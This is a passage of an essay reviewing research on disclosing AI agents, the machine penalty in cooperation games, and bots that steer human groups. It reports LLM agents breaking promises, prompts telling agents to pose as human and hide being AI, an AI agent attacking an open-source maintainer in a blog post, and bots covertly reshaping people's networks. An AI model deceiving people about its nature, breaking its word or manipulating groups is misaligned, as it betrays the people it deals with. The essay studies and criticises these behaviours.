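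In its guidelines on Article 50, the European Commission (2026) treats it as "obvious" that people are dealing with an AI only if an average member of the audience would have almost no doubt about it. General awareness that chatbots exist is not enough. A code-review chatbot open only to professional developers meets this standard, but a customer helpdesk chatbot does not, because people may think a human is replying.

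The notice has to come no later than the first interaction. A clause in the terms and conditions does not count, nor does a vague name like "assistant". The system must also be honest when someone asks whether it is an AI. One clear notice is usually enough, but some settings, such as financial advice and conversations with children, are likely to need reminders.

Under the guidelines, the duty to disclose does not cover software that communicates only with other software. It also does not cover AI-drafted messages that a person has properly reviewed and sent. A company could use this second exclusion to avoid disclosing its agents, but it would have to pay someone to review the messages. Having a person who could step in is not enough to remove the duty.

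The guidelines also require agents that act for someone, such as those that make bookings, handle correspondence or negotiate contracts, to disclose both that they are artificial and whom they act for. When a provider cannot predict whether an agent will contact people, it must build the agent to identify itself whenever such contact is reasonably likely. An agent like the one running Andon's Stockholm café would therefore have to tell a supplier's staff that it is an AI and that it is ordering for the café.

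The duty to name the client has a weaker legal basis than the duty to disclose the AI, because it comes from the Commission's interpretation of the article. In July, the European Commission's *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026) stated that the guidelines would apply only once the Commission had formally adopted them in all languages. The Commission's page *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), last updated on 5 November, describes them as adopted and provides the translations.

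National authorities do most of the enforcement, and fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover. Researchers can hide a bot's identity in an experiment if they developed the system solely for research, so they can continue to measure the drawbacks of disclosure.

### Could hiding an agent be justified?

Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues take seriously the idea that people might reasonably prefer not to know they are dealing with an AI if not knowing gets them better results. But an agent can't ask someone for permission to pass as human without revealing that it is an AI, so people would have to agree to a general policy in advance.

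They compare this with orchestras that hold auditions behind a screen so that a player's gender doesn't influence the jury. They acknowledge that the comparison has limits. A screen makes hiring both fairer and more efficient, whereas disguising a bot may make it more efficient but less respectful of the people it deals with. The jurors also know about the screen. A player's gender has no bearing on the music, but whether a partner is an AI can matter a great deal to someone deciding what to reveal, how far to rely on an answer or whether to have the conversation at all.

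A company could hide which messages come from an AI by announcing only that any message may come from a person or an AI. This would not be a lie, and the results of Dvorak and colleagues suggest that customers would mostly keep treating their partner as human. But people in the second study by Jiang and colleagues received a similar warning, and without icons they still underestimated the bots and overestimated the humans. A general notice also doesn't help someone who wants to deal only with people. The EU guidelines reject this approach too, giving "Services on this website use AI" as an example of an insufficient notice.

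People can have good reason to cooperate less once they know they are dealing with an AI. Some people cooperate out of concern for their partner's feelings. If they stop when they learn that the partner is a program, they are acting on a relevant fact, and an operator that hides this fact gets their generosity under false pretences. People who object to AI agents also can't act on their objection unless someone tells them that they are dealing with one.

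Concealment can also fail. Suppose 51% of customers cooperate with a disguised agent and 41% with an honest one, as in the estimates above, but only 20% of those who discover a disguise cooperate. If a share d of customers find out, 51 − 31d per cent cooperate with the disguised agent, which beats the honest agent only if d is below about a third. One published exposure could push d above that level for a whole fleet. In the experiment by Dvorak and colleagues, independent raters could seldom recognise ChatGPT from its choices alone, but in four of the five games they did better than chance when they could also read its reasons. Newer models may be harder to recognise, but leaked messages or employees could still reveal the disguise.

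A better objection to disclosure is that the penalty can fall on the client. Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues point out that nobody needs to be fair to a machine for its own sake. But a person who uses an agent because they find negotiating difficult, or don't speak the other side's language well, may get a worse deal as a result. Hiding the agent would protect that client, but the other side wouldn't know they were dealing with an AI. Reducing the penalty itself would be fairer, and Godazgar and colleagues note that other researchers have found smaller differences when labelled agents act fairly.

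Dvorak and colleagues also don't recommend secrecy. They argue that disclosure rules need to come with measures that give people better grounds for trust, such as rigorous independent testing. Such measures would help with distrust but not with exploitation.

### Saying whom the agent serves

A customer who knows only that a shopping adviser is an AI doesn't know who it works for. An agent working for the buyer should look for the lowest price, while one working for the shop has reason to steer the buyer towards a profitable product. Both may sound equally friendly, so the customer needs to know who the agent works for before deciding how much to believe it.

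*AI Agents and the Law* (2025) makes a similar argument from the law of agency, which governs people who act on another's behalf. Disclosure lets the other side decide whether to accept a transaction. The article adds that courts might hold developers liable for harm if the developers hide that an agent exists or whom it works for. Someone who has suffered a loss also needs to know where to complain. When an AI agent attacked the Matplotlib maintainer Scott Shambaugh in a blog post, he had no named operator to hold responsible.

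Naming the operator also makes reputations more accurate. Suppose nine companies run agents that keep 90% of their promises, while a tenth company's agents keep only 30%. If each company's agents are equally common and are labelled only "AI", customers will find that AI agents keep 84% of their promises. The tenth company benefits from the others' good conduct, much as the human candidates benefited from the bots' kindness in the studies by Jiang and colleagues. If customers can see each company's name, they can avoid the tenth and trust the rest a little more.

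Telling people that an AI is acting for a human won't necessarily make them more generous to it. In the bargaining experiment by Godazgar and colleagues, the instructions described players labelled as AI either as independent agents or as making decisions for a human. Players labelled as human earned about £0.16 more per round than those labelled as AI when the AI was described as independent, and £0.15 more when it was described as deciding for a human. The estimate of this difference is imprecise, and mentioning a human could plausibly have narrowed the gap by as much as £0.08 or widened it by as much as £0.07.

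This seems to conflict with the online experiment in which people shared almost twice as much when they knew that a person would receive the machine's earnings. The results may differ because those participants knew exactly who would get the money, while the bargainers were told only that some players might have delegated. A label such as "AI agent for Maria, who pays for this order" might work better than "AI delegate", but neither experiment tested naming the client.

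Disclosure can harm the client in other ways. A seller who learns that a wealthy company is behind an enquiry may raise the price, and a private person may not want every shop to know what they are looking for. Naming the operator might be enough when having someone accountable matters more than knowing who the client is, as long as an authority can trace the client after a dispute. This would protect privacy better but would not satisfy the current EU guidelines.

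A name is also useful only if it is true. A fraudster's agent could claim to act for a well-known bank, which would be worse than giving no name. The EU guidelines suggest that agents could prove their identity and authority with electronic credentials held in a digital wallet. Small operators would need a cheap way to get these credentials, or honest ones might be shut out.

Shops, websites and volunteer projects could also reduce the disadvantages agents face when they disclose that they are AIs. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) proposes "two-way transparency", under which agents disclose whom they serve and for what purpose, while platforms disclose how they treat agents. It would also require platforms to justify restrictions by pointing to actual or reasonably expected harm. A project short of reviewers could still limit agents' requests under such a rule.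 But a shop that turned away every labelled agent without a reason would mostly teach operators to leave off the label.

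## Agents that are fair instead of always generous

An operator that tells people they are dealing with an AI can still change how the AI behaves. People can easily exploit an agent that always cooperates, and they have no reason to cooperate with one that never does. In *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2026) tested a fair agent, which falls between these extremes, and found that people cooperated with it about as often as with one another.

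The 1,152 participants, all students in China, played ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, each time with a new partner. Before choosing, each player sent their partner two messages. Some students played with other students and the rest with agents running on OpenAI's GPT-4. Half knew whether their partners were humans or "intelligent machines", and the rest knew only that they could be either.

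The agents' instructions differed only in a short description of their character. Selfish agents cared only about their own payoff. Cooperative agents wanted both players to do well. Fair agents valued fairness and both players' payoffs, but gave their own slightly more weight. No agent had instructions about whether to cooperate or keep its promises.

Among students who knew what their partners were, cooperation with fair agents was 3.8 percentage points lower than cooperation between humans. That gap is about a ninth of the usual variation between people (d = −0.11) and could easily be due to chance. Cooperation was 16.9 points lower with cooperative agents (d = −0.52) and 26.5 points lower with selfish ones.

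This result doesn't rule out a penalty for fair agents. The plausible range for cooperation with them runs from 13 points lower than with humans to 5 points higher, which just includes a penalty as large as the one Karpus and colleagues found in their American prisoner's dilemma.

The students also came from different cities. *Overcoming the Machine Penalty with Imperfectly Fair AI Agents* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2024), an earlier, more detailed version of the article, reports that the sessions with labelled fair agents took place in Xi'an and all the other labelled sessions in Kunming. Some of the fair agents' advantage over cooperative ones may therefore be due to differences between the students in the two cities.

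The sessions without labels help with part of this problem, because students in Xi'an played with both humans and fair agents. Cooperation differed by only 2 points between the two. But fair agents there got only 4 points more cooperation than cooperative agents, a difference that chance could explain. The evidence that people treat fair agents much like humans is therefore stronger than the evidence that fairness gets more cooperation than generosity.

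### Agreements made and broken

If both players cooperated, each got 70 points, and if both defected, each got 40. If only one defected, the defector got 80 and the cooperator got 10. Cheating a cooperative partner therefore gained a player only 10 points, worth 0.6 yuan, while the partner lost 60. Most pairs agreed in their messages to cooperate, but nothing forced them to do it.

The percentages below come from the labelled sessions. The points are estimates of what each side earned after an agreement, assuming one player's decision to keep it was unrelated to the other's.

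| Partner | Rounds with an agreement | Agreements people kept | Agreements the partner kept | Person's average points | Partner's average points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another person | 75.5% | 54.8% | 54.8% | 51 | 51 |
| Fair agent | 87.5% | 43.2% | 90.4% | 71 | 38 |
| Cooperative agent | 81.1% | 31.8% | 100% | 77 | 29 |
| Selfish agent | 79.7% | 20.8% | 28.3% | 46 | 41 |

Fair agents matched humans on total cooperation partly because more people made agreements with them than with other humans. After agreeing, people broke their word to a fair agent 57% of the time and to another person 45% of the time, even though the agent was much more likely to keep its side. Some machine penalty therefore remained, but the higher number of agreements masked it in the total.

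The fair agents also failed to break even. If an agent could get 40 points by staying out, always cooperating would earn it more points only if people kept more than half of their agreements, since (40 − 10)/(70 − 10) = 0.5. People kept 55% of their agreements with humans but only 43% of those with fair agents.

Fair agents earned about 9 points more per agreement than cooperative ones. About 7 of those points came from people keeping more of their agreements, and only 2 came from the agents breaking theirs. An agent that people treated the same way but that never broke a promise would have earned 36 points instead of 38. The operator would therefore lose little by requiring agents to keep their promises, unless people behaved better because the agents sometimes broke them.

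Selfish agents earned slightly more than fair ones, but only because every partner was a stranger who had heard nothing about them. A shop that broke seven promises in ten would soon have no customers, because people would remember and tell others.

### What people believed others were doing

A descriptive norm is what people believe most others do in the same situation. Wang and colleagues measured this after the game by asking students to estimate how often the other participants had cooperated, and paid them for a correct answer. Students who had played with fair agents gave the highest estimates, higher even than those of students who had played with humans. Students who had played with cooperative agents were divided. Some expected others to return the agents' kindness, and some expected others to exploit it. Most of those who had played with selfish agents expected others to defect.

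These estimates predicted a student's own cooperation better than anything else in the survey. Someone who thinks most people treat an agent decently may feel that cheating it would be unacceptable. But the students gave their estimates after playing, and people often assume that others act as they do, so a student who had cooperated might have guessed that most others had too.

Students who played with agents also never saw how other people treated those agents. They may have based their estimates partly on the agents' own behaviour, much as the selectors studied by Jiang and colleagues credited humans with the bots' generosity. This can't be the full explanation, because people were still divided after playing with cooperative agents, which behaved best.

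The survey suggests that customer ratings can mislead operators when they choose agents. Students rated cooperative agents the most trustworthy and likeable of all partners, but these agents earned the least, and students thought them less intelligent than fair agents or humans. Among students who played with agents, those who rated their partners as intelligent and fair cooperated more, while rated trustworthiness made no clear difference after accounting for the other ratings.

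### The curve of broken promises

Wang and colleagues examined how each student's cooperation varied with the share of promises that student's agents had broken. Cooperation was higher with agents that broke a few promises than with agents that broke none, then fell steeply as broken promises became common. Based on the published coefficients, cooperation peaked when agents broke about 18% of their promises. If the model is a standard logistic one, a student who would cooperate 33% of the time with agents that kept every promise would cooperate about 39% of the time at the peak.

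The curve shows a correlation, as the researchers acknowledge, and nobody randomly assigned agents to break a given share of promises. It also combines all three characters. Cooperative agents broke no promises, most fair agents broke few, and selfish agents broke many. The rise at the left of the curve may therefore come from other differences between fair and cooperative agents, including what they wrote and the city where they played. The agents also saw how their earlier rounds had gone before they decided, so those results could have influenced how often they broke promises.

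Wang and colleagues suggest that fair agents do well because they resemble people, who are willing to cooperate but withdraw when others don't. The agents' broken promises only partly match this pattern. Specialists who read the agents' reasoning judged that the agents mostly defected to avoid being the only one to cooperate or ending up with less. The partner was new and had not yet chosen, so the agent was acting only on suspicion.

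Researchers could test whether broken promises help by giving the same fair agent to students in one city and preventing half of the copies from breaking promises. If people cooperated equally with both versions, occasionally breaking a promise would serve no purpose.

### Should an agent ever break its word?

The fair agents' conduct is partly defensible, since everyone knew that agreements in the game were not binding. The agents broke fewer than one agreement in ten, while people broke nearly half of their agreements with one another. Students still rated the fair agents more trustworthy than humans.

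Outside a game, however, people plan around promises. If the agents' defections were unrelated to what people did, about 4% of agreements (0.096 × 0.432) ended with an agent betraying someone who had kept their word. Each of those people got 10 points instead of 70. At that rate, a fleet that made a million agreements a year would betray about 41,000 honest people. One operator would be responsible for all of these betrayals, and the people affected could tell each other what happened, which the students had no chance to do.

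A deployed agent should therefore keep its promises, and the experiment gives no good reason to think that this would put it at much of a disadvantage. An agent that doubts its partner can protect itself without deceiving anyone by refusing to promise, asking for a deposit or letting the other side go first. It can also make a conditional promise, such as to deliver once the customer has paid.

An agent's instructions should be honest too. The prompts in the experiment described each agent as a human and told it not to reveal that it was an AI assistant. That did no harm in the labelled sessions, because the researchers had already told the students that the agents were AI. A company that copied those prompts into a customer service agent in the European Union would breach the disclosure rules there.

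### Answering in kind

Reciprocity means answering cooperation with cooperation and defection with defection. An agent that meets the same person repeatedly can do this without breaking a promise, because it can cooperate first and then respond to what the person does. GPT-5.2 mostly did this in Anwar and Georgalos's repeated games, and people who could talk to it cooperated readily.

Anwar and Georgalos conclude that conversation removes the machine penalty by helping both sides settle on cooperation. But the cooperative agents in China could talk too, and people broke two thirds of their agreements with them. One difference is that the Chinese students never met the same partner twice. Conversation may work best when the agent can later respond to a broken agreement.

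Reciprocity doesn't always work by itself either. The silent S++ algorithm that Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues tested also punished persistent defectors but still faced a machine penalty.

To reciprocate, an agent has to know what the other person did and have something to withhold. A shop's agent can see whether a customer paid last time and can refuse further credit, but even an assertive self-driving car can't reciprocate when a pedestrian steps in front of it. If an agent mistakes one honest customer in 20 for a cheat, those customers may become less cooperative. A good rule therefore includes some forgiveness and a way for people to correct the record.

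### Three rules for agents in a public goods game

Reciprocity can also change the incentives in a group. *Promoting Cooperation in the Public Goods Game using Artificial Intelligent Agents* (Hintze and Adami, 2024; published in *npj Complexity* in 2026) compares three policies in a simulation. Under the first, a government requires all AI agents to cooperate. Under the second, players decide how the agents around them behave. Under the third, agents mimic the player they are with.

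No people took part in the study, although *AI Agents That Mirror Human Behavior Can Shift Groups Toward Cooperation* (2026), a news report on it, refers to "human players". The model has 1,024 simulated players, each with some probability of contributing. Players who earn more leave more copies of themselves in the next generation, and occasional random changes introduce new behaviour. The simulation runs for 10,000 generations.

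Players meet in groups of five, and each chooses whether to contribute 1 unit. With a multiplier of r, each contribution returns r/5 to every member, so a player does better by free-riding when r is below 5.

Suppose r is 3, so each contribution returns 0.6 to every member. A player is in a group with two people who give nothing and two agents. The table shows what the player earns.

| Policy | Player gives nothing | Player contributes |
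|---|---|---|
| Agents must cooperate | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| Player sets the agents to cooperate | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| Agents mimic the player | 0 | 0.8 |

When agents must cooperate, they provide 1.2 whether or not the player contributes. A player who contributes still gives up 1 and gets back 0.6, so the player is better off free-riding. In the simulation, this policy increased total cooperation only by adding agents that cooperated, and did not make the players more cooperative.

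Players who control the agents decide separately whether to contribute themselves and whether to make the agents contribute. A player who contributes gives up 1 and gets back 0.6, a loss of 0.4. When an agent contributes, the player also gets 0.6 but gives up nothing. Players therefore gain most by making the agents contribute while contributing nothing themselves, and the simulated players evolved to do this.

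This result depends on who pays for the agents' contributions. If players had to pay, each contribution would cost them 1 and return 0.6, and selfish players would set their agents to give nothing as well. In the delegation experiments by Fernández Domingos and colleagues, people staked their own money and still often chose generous agents, but their groups had to reach a target or risk losing everything.

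Mimicry works by removing the reward for free-riding. A player who contributes earns 0.8 under all three policies, but a free-rider among mimics no longer gets 1.2 from the agents. Because the two mimics contribute when the player does, a player who puts in 1 gets back 3 × 0.6, or 1.8.

In general, let k be the number of other members and ρ the share of them who are agents. A player's contribution then brings in ρk more, and contributing pays when

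r(1 + ρk)/(k + 1) ≥ 1, which is the same as r ≥ (k + 1)/(1 + ρk).

With four other members, the multiplier must be at least 5 without agents, 2.5 with one mimicking agent, about 1.7 with two, and 1 with four. The simulations closely matched this formula.

### Why mimicry is harder in a real group

In the model, all the agents in a group copy one player, and only that player's earnings count in that round. Every player gets a turn as the one being copied. A real agent in a project team works with several people at once and makes a single contribution that they all share, so it can't reward one of them and withhold from another.

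Mutzner and colleagues tested something close to this with a bot that matched its group's average from the previous round, and people contributed no more than they did with other bots. The incentives help explain why. Giving an extra token cost a person 0.625 tokens. It raised the average by at most a third of a token, so the bot's response returned at most 0.125 tokens to that person in the next round. Conditional cooperators may respond to more than money, but this bot responded only slightly to any one person's contribution.

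An operator can get closer to the model by letting the agent decide separately how to treat each person. For example, a team's agent could help colleagues who do their share before helping others. The agent would need a reliable record of who did what, whereas Hintze and Adami assume that agents copy players without error. They also caution that real people respond to emotions and social norms as well as to payoffs.

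### A few bots in a human network

Research on adding bots to human networks began with a coordination problem, in which everyone wanted the same outcome, rather than a social dilemma. In *Locally noisy autonomous agents improve global human coordination in network experiments* (Shirado and Christakis, 2017), 4,000 people played a game in networks of 20, where players had to choose colours that differed from their neighbours'. A group could get stuck when each person's choice looked sensible locally. Three bots in central positions that occasionally chose at random shortened the median time to a solution by 55.6%.

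A social dilemma is harder, because people may know how to help the group but prefer not to. In *Network Engineering Using Autonomous Agents Increases Cooperation in Human Groups* (Shirado and Christakis, 2020), 1,024 people played for 30 rounds in networks of 16. A player could either pay 5 cents per neighbour to give every neighbour 10 cents, or give nothing to any of them. After each round, some players got a chance to make or cut a link.

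In most versions of the experiment that included bots, each person also had one bot as a neighbour. Neither bots that always cooperated nor bots that played tit-for-tat stopped cooperation from declining.

The failure of tit-for-tat is the best evidence from people against expecting too much of simple mimicry, although it is consistent with Hintze and Adami's model. People had about 5.4 neighbours, so cooperating cost them about 27 cents a round. The one bot that copied them gave back 10 cents in the next round. More than half of a person's neighbours would have had to be bots for copying alone to cover the cost.

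Other bots always cooperated but also offered people extra chances to change their links. The results depended heavily on which links they offered to change. Each row of the table is based on eight groups.

| What the bots offered | People cooperating at the start | People cooperating at the end |
|---|---|---|
| No bots | 65.1% | 36.4% |
| A link to make or cut, chosen at random | 67.2% | 68.1% |
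| A new link to someone who had cooperated | 69.9% | 31.7% |
| A chance to cut a link to someone who had defected | 60.4% | 79.4% |

Introducing people to cooperators backfired because defectors could also accept the introduction and then exploit their new neighbours. By contrast, cutting links to defectors left cooperators mostly among other cooperators. They gradually earned more than defectors, and some defectors began to cooperate. The groups that did best happened to start lowest, which may slightly exaggerate their rise but can't explain why they finished so far above the others.

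A single bot with five links also raised cooperation in a group of 16 people. It cut its links to neighbours who defected and offered cooperative neighbours a chance to drop any defectors they knew. It introduced a neighbour to another cooperator only when that neighbour was surrounded by cooperators. By the end, more than half of its interventions were introductions. This strategy had failed when bots used it from the start, but it worked once defectors had become isolated.

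These bots raised cooperation among people but were still generous to everyone, so they did not solve the operator's original problem. They do show that an agent can influence a group without punishing anyone directly, by helping people choose whom to deal with. An agent in an online marketplace could do the same by warning buyers about sellers who don't deliver.

### How many agents, and how strong an influence

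*On the optimal integration of intelligent agents into network systems* (Fu, Chen and Christakis, 2026) presents a mathematical model in which adding more agents helps only up to a point. Simulated people play the prisoner's dilemma with their neighbours and tend to copy the more successful ones. Bots occupy random positions in the network and never change their behaviour. Some do nothing, while others reward cooperators and give defectors nothing.

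Suppose cooperating costs c, gives the other player b, and everyone has k neighbours. For cooperation to become more common than defection in the long run, the share of rewarding bots has to exceed

(kc/b − 1)/(k − 1).

With k = 4, c = 2 and b = 5, the required share of bots is 20%. It would fall to 12.5% if the bots doubled the difference between how they treated cooperators and defectors. Bots that do nothing also help, because they reduce contact between cooperators and defectors, but they would have to make up 50%.

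Beyond a certain point, more bots reduce cooperation. The bots separate people from one another, so cooperators can't form clusters and defectors have fewer successful cooperators to copy. In the main example, cooperation peaked when bots made up between 40% and 50% of the network. Hintze and Adami's model has no such peak, because their players don't learn from neighbours and each additional mimic strengthens the incentive to contribute.

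An operator should not take 40% as a target. The formulas assume that payoffs have only a tiny effect on whom people copy. In the human experiment, one bot among 16 people was enough, though that bot could change who met whom. Real people may also respond less to clustering than models suggest. Suri and Watts (2011), in *Cooperation and Contagion in Web-Based, Networked Public Goods Experiments*, found that the shape of a fixed network had no significant effect on how much people contributed.

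Fu and colleagues also leave the question of where best to place the bots to future research, although in some additional simulations they placed agents that ran on language models at well-connected points.

### Steering people without their consent

Fu and colleagues call their approach "immersive control", meaning control through agents inside a network instead of an authority outside it. The main objection to this research is that people who join a group to share work or trade goods have not agreed to let someone else's agents rearrange their relationships, even for a good purpose.

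Hintze and Adami recognise that such agents raise questions of manipulation and consent, but they are too quick to suggest that people might easily accept the agents because cooperation is in everyone's interest. Sellers who cooperate to keep prices high harm their customers. People whom the bots help to isolate also lose out, and they may have defected by mistake or because they could not afford to contribute. Even people who share the goal may dislike the method. Shirado and Christakis warn that tightly clustered networks could encourage groupthink and echo chambers.

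The same techniques would work for someone with worse aims. A bot that can persuade cooperators to drop defectors could presumably persuade members of a party or union to drop dissenters. Christakis also co-wrote an article on how malicious swarms of AI agents can threaten democracy.

The bots in the 2020 experiment only made offers, which people could turn down. Most participants did not know that bots were present, but the link-cutting bots also worked in groups that knew which neighbours were bots and which offers came from them, so secrecy seems unnecessary. The researchers did not test whether people would still accept the offers if they knew that the bots were trying to isolate defectors.

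An agent that refuses credit to a customer who cheated it is protecting its owner's interests in its own dealings, and needs no more permission than a human shopkeeper would. But an agent that tries to change how people treat one another needs the group's agreement. Its operator should tell the group what the agent is trying to achieve and let members vote on its rules or switch it off. If the agent advises people to avoid someone, that person should be able to see the reason and challenge it.

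## Rewards, punishments and shared norms

A customer who feels no guilt about cheating a shop's agent may still pay in full because other people would disapprove or because they would lose a deposit. Neither reason depends on how the agent behaves. Operators and regulators can therefore try to change the situation in which people deal with agents, as well as the agents themselves.

Makovi, Sargsyan and colleagues (2023), in *Trust within human-machine collectives depends on the perceived consensus about cooperative norms*, tested whether people enforce cooperation with machines as they do with one another. Their game has four roles. A Helper starts with some money and either gives half to a Beneficiary, who has none, or keeps it all. A Punisher sees this choice and can give up a quarter of their own money to make a selfish Helper lose half. A Trustor then learns what either the Helper or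 the Punisher did and decides how much money to send that player. The amount triples, and the recipient decides how much to return.

Trustors were always human, but a bot could fill any other role. In the main study, 3,761 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk played for real money, and each figure in the table is based on about 300 people. Trust is the percentage of their money that Trustors sent. The last two rows show how much more they sent to players who had shared or punished than to players who had not.

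| Behaviour | Human Beneficiary | Bot Beneficiary |
|---|---|---|
| Helpers who shared | 86% | 59% |
| Punishers who punished a selfish Helper | 48% | 27% |
| Trust a Helper gained by sharing | 54 points | 36 points |
| Trust a Punisher gained by punishing | 21 points | 5 points |

Trustors sent similar shares of their money to Helpers who had shared with a bot (63%) and Helpers who had shared with a person (68%). The difference was larger for selfish Helpers. Trustors sent 27% to those who had kept everything from a bot, but only 14% to those who had kept everything from a person.

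Makovi and colleagues suggest that these results may reinforce one another. Defending a bot earns a Punisher little trust, so fewer people do it, and Helpers then have less to lose by being selfish. The reasons Helpers gave support only part of this explanation. When the Beneficiary was a bot, Helpers mentioned impressing Trustors somewhat less often, but mentioned fear of punishment about equally often. The biggest change was in appeals to morality or other principles, which fell from 47% to 21%.

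People punished 42% of bot Helpers that kept everything from a person, a rate not clearly different from the 48% for human Helpers. Bots that punished selfish people gained about as much trust as human Punishers did. Participants thus seemed to expect bots to treat people fairly while feeling less bound to treat bots fairly, the unequal obligation that Yasseri and colleagues describe.

### What people think others approve of

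In a further study with 2,514 people, Trustors estimated how many participants thought that Helpers should share, and they tended to guess too low. Those who perceived more agreement said they would reward sharing more. For every 10 points of perceived agreement, the extra trust they placed in a Helper who shared rose by about 2.6 points. The corresponding figure for punishing was only 1.1 points. These choices were hypothetical, and the link is a correlation.

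The researchers then ran two experiments in which they told Trustors that most people thought Helpers should share. In the first, they invited back Trustors from the main study about a year later. The message raised the trust that bots gained by sharing with people, from 44 points to 55, but made no clear difference for people who shared with bots. The second experiment compared Trustors who saw a message with others who did not. This time the message raised the trust that people gained by sharing with bots, from 37 points to 46, but made no clear difference for bots that shared.

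Each of the two experiments found an effect that the other did not, so neither effect is secure. The researchers' combined analysis supports a benefit for people who share with bots, but it remains unclear whether the bots benefit. Both experiments may also overstate the benefit, because the analysis left out people who did not believe the message. In the second experiment, this removed about a fifth of those who had seen the message, while people in the comparison group who would have doubted it were kept in.

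The messages also went only to Trustors, so the experiments can't show whether Helpers would have shared more. A shop could post a truthful sign saying that most customers think people should pay its AI agent what they owe, then check whether more customers do. In *Groundbreaking psychology research sheds light on the trust dynamics of human-machine collectives* (Dolan, 2023), Makovi said it "remains to be seen" whether people would act differently with bots in the field.

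### Letting people reward and punish

Two years later, *Rewards and punishments help humans overcome biases against cooperation partners assumed to be machines* (Makovi, Bonnefon and colleagues, 2025) studied groups in which every member could reward or punish the others. In the study, 1,988 people in the United States played 20 rounds of a public goods game in groups of four. Each player received 20 units per round, worth 10 cents, and the multiplier was 1.6.

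Some participants knew that their three partners were human. The researchers led others to believe that all three were machines, but these partners were human too. The deception ruled out the possibility that people cooperated less because a program played badly.

In some groups, players could respond to each partner's contribution at the end of a round. A reward cost the player 4 units and gave the partner 12, while a punishment cost the player 4 and took 12 from the partner. Some groups could only reward, some only punish, and some could choose either for each partner. The table shows how much less people contributed per round when they thought their partners were machines.

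| What players could see and do | Plausible range of the machine penalty, in units | Middle of the range |
|---|---|---|
| See only the group's total | 2.4 to 4.0 | 3.2 |
| See each contribution | 1.5 to 5.8 | 3.7 |
| See each contribution and reward | 2.2 to 5.9 | 4.1 |
| See each contribution and punish | 1.0 to 4.2 | 2.6 |
| See each contribution and do either | −1.5 to 2.3 | 0.4 |

Rewards and punishments each raised contributions, but neither alone removed the machine penalty. When players had both, the estimated penalty was about 90% smaller than when they could only see each contribution. The ranges are wide, however, so a penalty of 2 units could remain even with both. A rough calculation from the ranges also suggests that chance could explain why the combination did better than punishment alone.

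Groups with both tools gave 1.8 units more than groups with only one tool if they thought their partners were machines, but 1.0 less if they thought their partners were human. This decrease could be due to chance. If it is real, it accounts for more than a third of the narrowing of the gap, and that part would not help an operator.

Players also earned less with both tools than with rewards alone, with an average bonus of $3.83 compared with $4.21. Each reward turned 4 units into 12, and people gave fewer rewards when they could also punish. They rewarded supposed humans at 73% of opportunities when rewards were the only tool and 46% when they had both. For supposed machines, the rate fell from 47% to 31%. Punishments were rare throughout, at 2% to 4% of opportunities.

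Makovi and colleagues think the threat of punishment stopped people from testing how little they could get away with contributing. When only rewards were available, people who had received two or three of them from supposed machines tended to contribute less in the next round. This pattern largely disappeared when the machines could also punish. But the researchers noticed it only after looking at the data, so a new experiment is needed to confirm it.

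The combination may be unnecessary where an agent works mainly with people. In some groups that saw only the total, participants believed that just one or two of their partners were machines, and these participants contributed as much as people in all-human groups. Mutzner and colleagues likewise found that labelling one member as AI had little effect.

Whether real agents would use these powers well is also unclear, because the "machines" in this experiment rewarded and punished with human judgement. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) describes a public goods game among language models that could punish one another. In the human experiment used for comparison, the option to punish raised final contributions by about 12 tokens. Among the models, it lowered them by 0.25 to 2.32 tokens. The models often punished the most conspicuous contributor and showed no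 sign of retaliating for earlier punishment. Until agents do better, an operator should tie any penalty to a fixed rule instead of leaving it to the agent's discretion.

### How large a penalty has to be

Suppose a person gains g by defecting, and the operator detects the defection and collects a penalty F with probability q. Someone who cares only about money will be deterred when the expected penalty is larger than the gain:

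qF > g, which is the same as F > g/q.

For example, a customer can gain $10 by falsely telling a shop's agent that an order never arrived. The shop detects half of these false claims, but it still has to find the customer and collect the money.

| Customer | False claims the shop notices | Chance of then collecting | q | Penalty must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular with a verified account | 50% | 100% | 50% | $20 |
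| One-time customer with few details on file | 50% | 10% | 5% | $200 |
| Anonymous one-time customer | 50% | 0% | 0% | No penalty is enough |

The shop may not need to fine the regular. If each future order is worth $1 to that customer, a ban that prevents more than 20 orders is enough. But a customer who never meant to return loses nothing from a ban. Traffic fines have the same weakness against drivers nobody can identify.

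Large penalties are also dangerous when the shop makes mistakes. If it wrongly penalises an honest customer with probability e, that customer expects to lose eF, so the penalty must exceed g/(q − e) to deter cheating. With q at 5% and e at 2%, the minimum penalty rises from $200 to about $333, and honest customers lose an average of $6.67 per order to false accusations. The error rate might even be higher than the rate at which the shop catches cheats, because honest customers give their real names and are easier to charge, and then no penalty would make honesty more profitable than cheating.

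Deterrence also fails if people expect the operator not to follow through. Participants in the experiment by Anwar and Georgalos carried out their threats to punish only about half the time. A customer who expects the same of a shop will treat q as half as large, which doubles the penalty needed. A programmed rule can carry out threats more consistently than a person can.

Bystanders are unlikely to punish people who cheat AI agents. Participants in the 2023 experiments had to spend a quarter of their money to punish someone, and they gained hardly any trust by defending a bot. Similarly, someone who reports a stranger for cheating a shop's agent would spend time on it and could expect little thanks.

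### Deposits, records, contracts and mediators

A deposit removes the need to find the culprit, because someone already holds the money. In the example above, a deposit of just over $20 would deter the anonymous customer as well as a fine of just over $200 would deter the one-time customer. But $20 is a lot to ask of someone buying a $10 item, and some honest customers would go elsewhere or couldn't afford it. If the shop held the deposit, customers would also have to trust the shop to return it, so a neutral party should hold it instead. Deposits are impractical for encounters that nobody arranges in advance, such as a pedestrian stepping in front of a car.

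A reputation record gives a single encounter later consequences, because the next partner can see what happened. In the 2023 experiments, Trustors provided those consequences. *Effects of morality and reputation on sharing behaviors in human-robot teams* also reports that concern for reputation helped explain the link between moral constraints and sharing. But a record has little effect if people can start again under a new name, as banned users did at curl.

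*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared reputation with three other arrangements. Six language models played four social dilemmas, with no human players, and made more than 50,000 decisions. They were instructed to maximise their own points. One of the games was a prisoner's dilemma in which two cooperators get 2 points each, two defectors get 1 each, and a player who defects on a cooperator gets 3 while the cooperator gets 0.

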